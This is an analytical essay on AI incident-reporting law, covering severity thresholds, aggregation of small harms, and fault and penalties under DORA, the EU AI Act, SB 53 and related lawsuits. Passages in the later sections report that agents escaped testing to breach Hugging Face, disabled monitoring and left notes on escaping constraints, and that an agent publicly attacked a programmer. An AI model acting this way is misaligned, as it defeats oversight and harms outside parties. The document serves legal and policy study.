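Lawyers disagree about whether general incidents, which fall below the lowest numerical threshold, must be reported at all. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* says that the deadlines apply to incidents of every grade. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) say that the duty starts at the second grade. The second reading seems more likely, since Yang found that the official reporting website offers only the top three grades. But he adds that the measures contain no explicit exemption and that a cautious company may want to report general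 incidents anyway.

Unlike a single threshold, grades let the response increase with the severity of the incident. If an incident is major or worse, provincial officials must pass the report to the national cyberspace regulator within an hour.

The classification of Failure C depends on the kind of company. The loss of 120,000 euros is about a million yuan, well below the lowest figure in the table, so for an ordinary company the outage would be a general incident. If the bank were critical infrastructure and payments were its main function, five hours without them would make the outage major.

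### What fixed numbers get wrong

A fixed number treats nearly identical events differently. DORA's downtime threshold is two hours, so an outage of 121 minutes crosses it and one of 119 minutes does not, though the harm is essentially the same. The regulators could easily have chosen another figure. When they consulted on a draft in 2023, the German banks' association Bankenverband (2023) called two hours too short and asked for at least four to eight. The draft also set a threshold of 50,000 affected clients, which EMA (2023), a trade body for electronic-money firms, considered too low for medium and large firms. The regulators raised that threshold to 100,000 in the final version but kept the two-hour limit.

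Requiring two thresholds makes the cut-offs less arbitrary. If the limit on downtime were eight hours, Failure C would still be major because it would still meet the thresholds for share of customers and cost. It would not be major if it also fell below one of those, for example if the bank's costs were 90,000 euros.

Numerical thresholds can also favour large or small firms, depending on whether they use a percentage or a fixed count. A large firm can fail an enormous number of people before it reaches 10% of its clients, while a small firm may have too few clients ever to reach a fixed count of 100,000. BVI (2023), which represents German investment funds, raised the problem with fixed counts when it asked for percentages for smaller institutions. FIA (2023), a trade body for derivatives markets, made the opposite complaint, that a short night-time outage of a banking app could easily exceed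 the draft's threshold of 50,000 clients without affecting anyone.

DORA deals with this by setting both a percentage and a fixed count and applying whichever is lower. The two are equal at a million clients, so the percentage applies to smaller firms and the fixed count to larger ones. An AI law would need a fixed count even more than a financial law does. The roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users who show mental health risk factors are less than 0.1% of its weekly users, so a 10% threshold would exclude them, but a threshold of 100,000 people would include them.

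Companies may also choose their figures to stay below a threshold. DORA measures the share of clients "using the affected service", and a bank has some freedom in defining the service. If the bank in failure C treated the payment assistant as part of a mobile banking service with 2 million users, the outage would affect 3% of clients instead of 12%. Similarly, a car company makes its own estimate of whether a dent will cost more than $1,000 to repair. Some rules limit this freedom. Under NIS2, a company that cannot count the affected users must use the highest number it thinks possible, while DORA lets firms estimate from comparable periods. The European Supervisory Authorities found that firms reported in different ways, and they suspect that banks labelled too few incidents as payment-related, though confusion is as likely an explanation as cheating.

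Harm with no natural unit is the hardest to measure against a threshold. Gomez and colleagues found that psychological distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity did not fit the severity scales they used. A wave of non-consensual deepfakes reached the middle level in several categories of harm, but the scales could not combine these into a higher score. Harm that can be counted, as in Failure B, the biased hiring tool, can also be difficult to score. Even a company that knew which 40,000 rejections were wrong would have to decide whether to compare them with all applicants or only with those from the same ethnic group, and the two percentages could be very different.

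Regulators sometimes count a proxy for harm instead. China's measures use reposts and views to help judge how far illegal or harmful information has spread from a hacked government or news website. The threshold is 1,000 reposts for a significant incident and 100,000 for a particularly major one. Anyone can check such a figure, but it measures attention rather than harm. A false evacuation order reposted 900 times may do more damage than an obscene joke reposted 100,000 times.

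### What people can count in a few hours

The main argument for numerical thresholds is that engineers can apply them in the first hours of an outage, when they are the people who know what is happening. Engineers can time the outage and count failed payments, but they cannot easily judge whether a failure "significantly interferes" with a fundamental right, and a lawyer who could might need weeks. DORA's four-hour deadline would be unrealistic if classification required a legal opinion.

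NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours of work, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. It defined "crash" in broad, objective terms so that companies would not have to make subjective decisions about what counts. Companies also do not have to verify the facts first, because an allegation that someone went to hospital is enough to start the five-day reporting period.

Numerical thresholds can still be hard to apply. According to the European Commission, many firms that responded to the consultation on DORA's criteria found them too complex to use while handling an incident. The cost threshold has been especially troublesome. AFME wants it removed because banks often cannot separate the cost of one incident from their general spending, and the costs they can identify immediately rarely reach 100,000 euros. A large share of DORA reports list no cost or leave the field empty,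 which suggests that the complaint is not just lobbying.

A numerical threshold is therefore useful for the first report only if the company's systems already record the quantity. Minutes of downtime, failed transactions and affected accounts meet this condition, as would the number of outside computers a model entered without permission. Total cost and psychological harm do not, so a law that needs them should require them in a later report. Numerical thresholds also work best alongside triggers that require no counting. Under NIS2 and the American crash order, one death is enough to trigger a report, as is one malicious break-in under DORA. An AI law built this way would require a report of failure A because a patient died and of failure D because a model broke in. It would use numbers only for failures like C, where scale is the main concern.

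## Adding up failures that are each too small to count

A failure can fall below a severity threshold only because the law treats it separately from similar failures. Suppose a fault in a bank's payment assistant takes 2 euros from each of 5,000 customers every week. The weekly loss is 10,000 euros, too little to cross most financial thresholds. Over a year, the loss is 520,000 euros, more than four times the loss in failure C, the five-hour payment outage.

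Some harm shows up only across many events. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of VAERS, the American system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. One report of a fever after an injection proves little, so the reports have to be examined together. The same is true of the rejection letters from the biased hiring tool in failure B.

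A law that adds failures together has to specify what links them, how close in time they must be and who has to notice the pattern. AI law has barely begun to address these questions. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments. Older areas of law offer at least three answers.

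### A series of attacks on one state

A state that suffers an "armed attack" may use force in self-defence. Lesser uses of force are also illegal but do not give the victim this right.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, ruled on Nicaragua's complaint that the United States had mined its waters and armed rebels against its government. The United States said it was defending Nicaragua's neighbours. The judges held that sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if its "scale and effects" go beyond those of a "mere frontier incident". They attributed several incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica to Nicaragua, but had too little information to decide whether these amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. They rejected the American defence anyway, because neither country had asked for help as the victim of an armed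 attack.

The question came up again in the *Oil Platforms* case. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, an American-flagged tanker, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the American navy attacked two Iranian oil platforms. The United States called the missile the latest in a series of Iranian attacks, which also included mines and gunfire at helicopters. The International Court of Justice (2003) found too little evidence that Iran had fired the missile. It then decided that, even if Iran was responsible for all the attacks, the missile was not an armed attack "in itself or in combination" with the rest. The judges would have had little reason to consider the combination if small attacks could not add up to an armed attack, though they never said that they can.

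The Court looked for a common attacker and a common target. One of the ships did not fly the American flag, and nobody had shown that the mines were meant for American vessels. The missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at a particular ship. The Court set no time limit for counting incidents together. The incidents in *Oil Platforms* fell within three months, while the Nicaraguan incursions stretched from 1982 to 1984. In both cases the victim had to recognise that it had been attacked, and a state that claims self-defence has to prove the attack.

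A common target is a poor basis for grouping AI failures. A faulty model can harm fifty strangers in fifty cities who may have nothing in common except the model.

### Recurring outages with one root cause

DORA, the EU law on the financial sector's computer systems, links incidents by their cause. Under the European Commission's supplementary regulation, incidents that are not major individually count as one major incident if three conditions hold:

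- They have happened at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Suppose a bank has 500,000 customers, and its payment assistant fails for 70 minutes in January, affecting 30,000 of them. In April the same fault stops the assistant for 75 minutes and affects 32,000 other customers. Neither outage reaches DORA's thresholds of two hours' downtime and 10% of customers. Together they last 145 minutes and affect 12.4% of customers, so the bank must report them as one major incident. If both outages had affected the same customers, it would be less clear whether the bank had to report them, because the recurrence rule does not specify whether to count a person twice.

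This rule exists partly because of the total harm, but also because repeated incidents with a similar cause can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk, as the European Commission explains. Firms must check for such patterns every month, though the rule exempts the smallest firms. The Commission also designed the standard reporting form to allow for recurring incidents.

Each firm checks only its own incidents. If twenty banks use the same AI model and it causes a small outage at each of them, every bank may miss the pattern. An AI law could avoid this by requiring the model's developer to do the monthly check, since the developer may hear from all twenty.

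The harder problem is defining a root cause. Two outages caused by an expired security certificate clearly share one. Two harmful answers from a chatbot come from the same model but may have unrelated causes. If sharing a model is enough, a developer has to add up nearly everything that goes wrong. If the law requires the same specific defect, the developer may rarely be able to prove a link. The word "apparent" helps a little, since it means proof is not required.

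### Small harm to many people

The Federal Trade Commission can act against American companies for "unfair" practices. Under its 1980 policy statement, a practice is unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Trivial harm does not qualify, but a footnote adds that an injury may be substantial if it "does a small harm to a large number of people" or creates a significant risk of concrete harm.

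An online shop whose software overcharged 5,000 customers by $2 every week would probably meet all three tests, since customers gain nothing from the error and many would never notice it. A judge who applied a de minimis rule to each customer separately might see only a trivial loss.

The company's practice links the injuries, and the statement sets no period within which they must occur. The FTC has to notice the pattern on its own, because the ban on unfair practices allows it to sanction companies but does not require them to report anything.

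The statement covers financial and health harms better than emotional ones. Emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, although the FTC allowed for exceptions in extreme cases with a clear tangible injury. A chatbot that worsened users' psychosis could qualify as a health risk, but the harm from humiliating images would be harder to fit under the statement.

The results of such an open standard depend heavily on who applies it. According to an account published by the FTC, the agency misused its unfairness power in the 1970s, which alarmed Congress, and then almost entirely avoided using it in the 1990s. Congress wrote the principles of the 1980 statement into law in 1994. Having to weigh costs and benefits restrains an agency that has months to investigate, but a company could hardly do this within a reporting deadline of a few days.

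### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues built aggregation into their 2026 test for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The test consists of eight criteria, which assessors apply in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
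4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, assessors judge them as a group.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

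If the answer to the third question is yes, the incident leads to escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. Otherwise, escalation normally requires level 4 harm and spread across borders. Less severe incidents can lead to an alert, in which governments share information or offer help. Assessors discard the rest.

The fourth criterion resembles DORA's rule but defines root causes more broadly. Incidents can share a technical cause, a capability of the model or a context, and each type of root cause has its own time window. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 might therefore form one group, since in each case a model used its hacking ability on an outside organisation.

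| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group uses Anthropic's Claude for cyber-espionage | Escalate |
| Thousands of users make sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign that uses AI | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
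| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role is unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later commits a school shooting | Discard |

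The Israeli case fell under the military exclusion, and in the shooting case AI was a missed chance to detect the danger, not a cause of it. The ricin result is harder to defend, because an alert would at least have prompted someone to ask whether a chatbot had helped with the poison. The developer's records might show whether one had, and if so, the test would have required immediate escalation.

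The exercise is more useful for finding where the test is hard to apply than for measuring its accuracy. Five of the ten cases led to escalation, but the researchers designed the test, chose the cases and judged the results themselves, and no outside standard exists for which incidents deserved a response. The cases also overlap, since the influence campaign and the planted disinformation share an entry in the AI Incident Database.

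### Four ways to miss an incident

The strains led Gomez and colleagues to identify four drafting patterns that hide failures. They also found most of these patterns in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

SB 53's rule on stolen model weights is an example of waiting for confirmed harm before requiring a report. The researchers would require a report before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. They misquote the rule as also covering thefts that lead to property damage, so it covers fewer thefts than they suggest.

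SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm from "a single incident". If a model acting without human oversight extorted $30 million from each of 40 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion, but each extortion would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. The July 2025 draft, which did not require a single incident, might have covered this. Adding incidents together would not have made the summer's break-ins reportable as harm, however, because nobody was hurt in any of them.

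Some severity thresholds use legal terms that nobody can test in time, and the main example is "an infringement of fundamental rights". In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest choosing measurable substitutes before an incident happens.

A duty to report within 15 days of discovering an incident makes little sense for a continuing harm that has no identifiable beginning and no end.

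The researchers trace all four to the same weakness. A trigger needs a definition of the harm, and the definition is useful only if someone has the data to apply it. Where definitions or data are missing, drafters fall back on harms that people already know how to count, such as deaths and damaged property.

### Adding up different kinds of harm

Sexualised deepfakes show why aggregation matters and how hard it is to score. In January 2026 the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the images that Grok posted on X over 24 hours. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, or roughly 160,000 in the day. The other top five sites for such content averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

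Gomez and colleagues describe 6,700 as the peak rate of non-consensual images. Oh's figure is an average over a day and counts suggestive images, which may not all be non-consensual. Even so, the number of images is clearly large, and thousands of users produced them without coordinating.

On the researchers' five-level scale, one such image might score 2 or 3, and they write that the whole wave reaches 4 or 5. But elsewhere in the paper they report that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category. By the written rules, neither case should have escalated on severity. The assessors may have relied instead on their own judgment or on the strong reaction of regulators. The New York Times (2026) reported that governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations into the images.

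Both cases scored low because the scale fits psychological harm poorly and cannot combine several scores of 3. The fourth criterion lets assessors add up many events, but not several kinds of harm from the same events.

DORA already combines categories, since an incident is usually major only if it crosses two thresholds of different kinds. An AI scale could similarly treat level 3 in three categories as level 4. Assessors would have to avoid counting one harm twice, because a victim's humiliation could be recorded under both distress and dignity. They would also need to consider who the victims are, because the scale gives no extra weight to an image of a child, although the law treats it very differently from an image of an adult.

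### Harm without a beginning or an end

Unlike the deepfakes, which surged at a particular time, psychological harm to chatbot users is ongoing, so there is no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues interpret OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users as covering psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI's original post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), applies the 0.07% figure only to possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another group, 0.15% of weekly users, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the two groups partly overlap. With 800 million weekly users, these shares equal 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

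Neither figure measures how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some people experience psychosis or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms in its detection method to find more real cases. The size of the group is therefore weak evidence of harm, but a sudden increase after a model change would be much more informative.

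Gomez and colleagues propose a trigger based on an abnormal change in a harm's rate, severity or distribution. They borrow the idea from finance, where firms track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Companies would need to agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, before anyone could set the limits.

The table uses an invented rule that requires a report if the rate stays at or above 0.0875% (25% above a baseline of 0.07%) for two weeks.

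| Situation | Weekly users | Rate | People flagged | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 800 million | 0.070% | 560,000 | No |
| Normal variation | 800 million | 0.074% | 592,000 | No |
| Two weeks after a model update | 800 million | 0.090% | 720,000 | Yes |
| More users, same rate | 1 billion | 0.070% | 700,000 | No |

The update adds 160,000 people to the flagged group and triggers a report, while growth in the number of users adds 140,000 and does not trigger one. Treating them differently is reasonable if the aim is to find faults in the model, but not if it is to track the total burden on health services.

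The choice of baseline matters as much as the limit. If the rate rises by 2% a month from a fixed baseline of 0.07%, it passes the limit in the twelfth month. But if the baseline is the average of the previous three months, the baseline rises too, and the rule never requires a report, even though the rate doubles in about three years. Legislators should therefore set a fixed baseline and change it only deliberately.

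Changes in measurement can also distort the rate. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly affect figures for such rare conversations, and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. A detector that found 30% more cases would raise the rate to 0.091% and trigger a report even if users' health had not changed, while a less sensitive detector could hide a real increase. Running the old and new methods side by side for a few weeks would reveal either problem.

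### Would every large provider have to report all the time?

The obvious objection to aggregation is that a service with enough users will always cross the reporting threshold. If one in 5,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had a harmful conversation, 160,000 people would be affected each week, which exceeds DORA's threshold of 100,000 clients. The company would file a report every week, and the authority would soon stop reading them. Gomez and colleagues found the same flaw in their own test, because a continuous, worldwide harm always meets the criteria for international spread.

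This objection defeats a rule that simply adds up everything a company's systems do wrong, but it is much weaker against one that requires a common cause, sets a time window or is triggered by a change in the rate. DORA has a recurrence rule, and its first year of reports does not seem to have overwhelmed the authorities. Outages are easier to tell apart than conversations, though, so DORA's example shows only that a rule can add incidents together without overwhelming an authority.

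Under a rate-based trigger, the authority would not learn about harm that is serious but stable. Providers could publish their rates every three months, so that the authority knew the usual level without receiving repeated incident reports. This would also address the complaint that aggregation penalizes large providers, since they would file incident reports only when their rates changed.

Comparing providers would be harder because, as Gomez and colleagues note, OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things. Anthropic looks for conversations with the potential to disempower users, and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Finding patterns across companies requires shared definitions and data. Even those would miss some cases, since according to Gomez and Machado, some influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems and only intelligence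 agencies and journalists found them.

Someone must also decide when a stable rate is too high. The Bank of England makes financial firms set a limit beyond which disruption is intolerable. If AI developers chose their own limits, each would have a reason to set its limit just above its current rate. An authority could set the limit instead, but first it would need to know how common the same symptoms are among similar people who do not use chatbots.

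## Fault: what turns a reportable failure into a punishable one

Under a law like the EU's AI Act, a company may have to report a death it could not have prevented, even though it has done nothing punishable. An authority could also fine a company for skipping the tests the law requires, even if by luck its system harms nobody and there is no incident to report.

Whether an incident must be reported depends mostly on harm. Punishment requires a breach, meaning that someone broke a legal duty, and often fault, meaning that they did so deliberately or carelessly. Harm usually affects the punishment by making it larger.

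### Fines under the EU's AI Act

Article 99, in the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII*, sets three maximum fines according to the duty a company broke.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using AI in a way the Act bans outright | 35 million euros or 7% of yearly worldwide turnover |
| Breaking the listed duties of providers, users and others in the supply chain | 15 million euros or 3% |
| Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it asks | 7.5 million euros or 1% |

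For a large company, the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 60 million euros in the second tier. For a small or medium-sized company, the maximum is the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of 10 million euros could be fined at most 300,000 euros for the same breach. A company can be fined under any of the tiers even if no one was harmed.

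The second tier of fines does not list Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents. It does list the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems, including the duty to tell the provider about a serious incident. A hospital that hid a death from its software supplier would therefore risk a second-tier fine, while a supplier that hid the death from the authority might not. The authority could try to fine the supplier under its duty to have a reporting procedure, which is listed. Otherwise the penalty depends on national law. The Act was vague about such penalties until July 2026, when an amendment required member states to set penalties for "any infringement" and explicitly mentioned fines.

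Article 99(7) lists what authorities should consider when they decide whether to impose a fine and how large to make it. Some factors concern consequences, such as the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. Others concern conduct, such as whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, what precautions it had taken, whether it reported the breach and what it did to help those affected. Authorities should also consider the company's size and any money it made or saved from the breach.

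The factors in Article 99(7) resemble character, gravity and scale, but a slightly less serious breach leads to a slightly smaller fine, whereas an event just short of a reporting threshold leads to no report at all. The exact position of a line therefore matters much less under Article 99(7). But like the ICC's gravity factors, these have no weights, so a company can't easily predict its fine.

Article 99 lists intent and negligence as factors to consider but does not say a fine requires either. The EU's data-protection law lists similar factors, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* that authorities may fine a company under that law only for an intentional or negligent breach. The Court might well read Article 99 the same way. That reading would protect few companies, because the Court counts a breach as negligent if the company could not have been unaware that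 its conduct was unlawful.

The European Commission's *Article 101* explicitly requires fault for fines on providers of general-purpose models. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". The same maximum fine applies to a provider that withholds documents or refuses access to a model. The proceedings that the Commission is reportedly planning against OpenAI and Anthropic would come under this article, so the Commission would have to prove at least negligence.

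The size of a fine under Article 101 depends on the nature, gravity and duration "of the infringement", with no mention of its consequences or the number of people affected. A provider whose careless testing hurt nobody would therefore find it harder to argue for a small fine. The Commission must also consider any promises the provider made under a code of practice.

### Penalties in California, New York and Illinois

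California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, four kinds of violation qualify:

- failing to publish or submit a required document
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow the developer's own safety framework, the document in which it explains how it manages catastrophic risks.

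The size of the penalty depends on "the severity of the violation", which SB 53 does not define. Suppose a developer reports an incident three days late, and the incident killed 60 people. The violation is mild if severity means the length of the delay, and very serious if it includes the deaths. The wording favours the first reading, because the violation is the late report. A judge could still consider harm caused by the delay, for instance if an earlier warning would have saved someone.

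Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, can face this penalty. But National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) explains that every developer of a frontier model must report critical safety incidents. The law therefore requires a start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money to report an incident, but sets no penalty if it doesn't.

New York's RAISE Act covers the same four kinds of violation from January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with the amount again depending on severity. Illinois's SB 315 has the same maximums, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

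None of these penalty provisions mentions intent or negligence. Fault matters mainly for false statements, since California and Illinois excuse some statements that a developer made in good faith.

The state penalty limits used to be much higher. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 records a cut from $10 million to $1 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales, while the EU's 3% limit would be $600 million. The state penalties are unlikely to deter a company of that size, although publicly losing a case might.

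### A complaint without an incident

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own framework. Nobody claimed that the model had hurt anyone.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, for example to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not seem to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

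OpenAI replied that the model needed the safeguards only if it also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

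OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.3-Codex* contains evidence for both sides. In simulated hacking of computer networks, the model succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of a separate set of multi-stage hacking tasks run by a security company.

OpenAI's test results do not settle the matter, because the first question is whether the framework required autonomy at all. If the framework is unclear, the ambiguity should probably count against OpenAI. A defendant deserves some protection when legislators write an unclear rule, but OpenAI wrote this one and could have clarified it before applying it to a new product. If ambiguity were a good defence, every developer would have a reason to write a vague framework.

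This kind of liability creates more legal risk for developers that commit to strict safeguards than for those that promise very little, because a minimal promise is hard to break. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, similarly said that SB 53 demands little, since a company may choose its own safety plan and change it, as long as it neither breaks the plan nor lies about it. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

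### How bad does the fault have to be?

Other areas of law distinguish ordinary errors from those bad enough to justify a penalty or compensation, and three of their tests could be useful for AI.

Aviation law has the most protective test. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report certain safety events within 72 hours. Subject to national criminal law, governments may not bring proceedings over an unintended breach that they learned of only through such a report, and employers may not use such reports to punish staff.

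The protection has two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", combined with a profound failure to take the care that was evidently necessary, where that failure caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. For example, a controller who mishears a flight number is protected, but one who switches off a collision alarm because the noise annoys him probably is not.

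EU law also limits when people can claim compensation from a government that has broken it. Brasserie du Pêcheur, a French brewery, had to stop exporting to Germany in 1981 because its beer did not meet German purity rules. The EU's Court of Justice later found those rules illegal. In 1996 the court held that Germany owed compensation only if its breach was "sufficiently serious". For a legislature with wide discretion, that meant it had "manifestly and gravely disregarded" the limits of that discretion. Courts should consider how clear the broken rule was, whether the breach was intentional and whether a mistake about the law was excusable. The brewery eventually lost in the German courts, largely because it had not been clear at the time that a German ban on additives was illegal.

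Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a British company commits corporate manslaughter if the way it organises its activities causes a death through a "gross breach" of its duty of care. A breach is gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected". Senior managers' decisions must be a substantial part of the breach. Juries must consider whether the company broke health and safety law and how seriously, and they may consider whether its culture encouraged or tolerated such failures.

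The first conviction shows how such a test works. In 2008 Alex Wright, a young geologist, was taking soil samples in a pit about 3.5 metres deep when its unsupported sides collapsed and killed him. Industry guidance was that nobody should enter an unsupported pit deeper than 1.2 metres. In 2011 a jury convicted his employer, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, and the judge fined it £385,000. The Court of Appeal upheld the fine even though it might put the small company out of business.

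A death does not by itself make a breach gross. In 2016 a judge stopped the trial of an English hospital trust over the death of Frances Cappuccini after an emergency caesarean section, because he found the evidence too weak for a jury to convict. Many AI failures in hospitals would probably look more like this case than the unsupported pit case, since several people and systems contribute to a patient's treatment and perhaps none of their errors is extreme.

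Both the manslaughter test and the aviation test depend on what a careful person would have done, so they are hard to apply where nobody has settled what careful practice is. Builders have long known that deep pits collapse, but AI developers have few established rules for containing a model that can hack. Courts can, however, compare a developer's conduct with published safety frameworks and with experience. Before July 2026 a developer might have argued that a model's escape from a test was a remote possibility, but after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face this risk is much closer to "obvious".

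### Lawsuits that need no reportable incident

Authorities can also punish AI companies under general laws that have no incident threshold. Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents. The demands concern marketing materials and privacy policies as well as security incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

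The request for marketing materials makes sense because the FTC can act against deceptive claims. It must show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that the claim mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was hurt. If a developer advertised constant monitoring of its models and did not monitor them, the claim could be deceptive even if the models never failed. The agency's separate power over unfair practices does require substantial injury.

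But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually obtains an order that forbids the conduct, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. A developer that has never been in trouble with the agency therefore faces less of a threat.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach, which the state's emergency office had said was not reportable under SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

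The case is mostly about fault. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

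Fifteen other attorneys general had made a similar argument in August, writing to OpenAI that the company was "on notice of the risks" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They cited press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that earlier tests had disconnected monitoring systems. They thought OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws.

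OpenAI says that the California lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If other careful developers have the same problem, OpenAI may not have fallen far below what anyone could reasonably expect of it. But this reply could also hurt OpenAI, because the company should have prepared for a danger that the whole industry has identified.

Even these general laws have some severity requirements. Under California law, a public nuisance must affect a whole community or a "considerable number of persons", and the known victims of the breach were few. Bonta therefore relies on the danger to everyone who uses a computer connected to the internet, and a court may or may not accept a risk that broad. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit avoids this problem because it concerns alleged harm to ChatGPT's many users. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation under the state's consumer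 law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Does punishment silence reports?

Denmark provides some of the best-known evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports. In 2001 it protected air traffic controllers and pilots from punishment for most errors they reported. Reports to Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after.

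Protection from punishment may not explain all of the very large increase in Danish reports. The same reform also made reporting compulsory, kept reports confidential and allowed fines for people who failed to report. The Danish figures are good evidence that this combination works, but weaker evidence that immunity alone would. Few companies joined the American railway scheme that copied aviation's protections.

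The Californian lawsuit raises the same concern for AI. In his complaint, Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its admission that agents working inside the company were able to disable monitoring. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish less. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all its known incidents. If he is right, voluntary disclosure did not provide what the state wanted, and a threat of punishment may be necessary to get it.

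The usual objection to immunity is that it removes deterrence, since a careless company could escape a penalty just by filing a report. Aviation partly avoids this by protecting only unintended errors. In the American system, a pilot can avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report only if the violation was inadvertent and the regulator has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. Even then, the regulator can record the violation.

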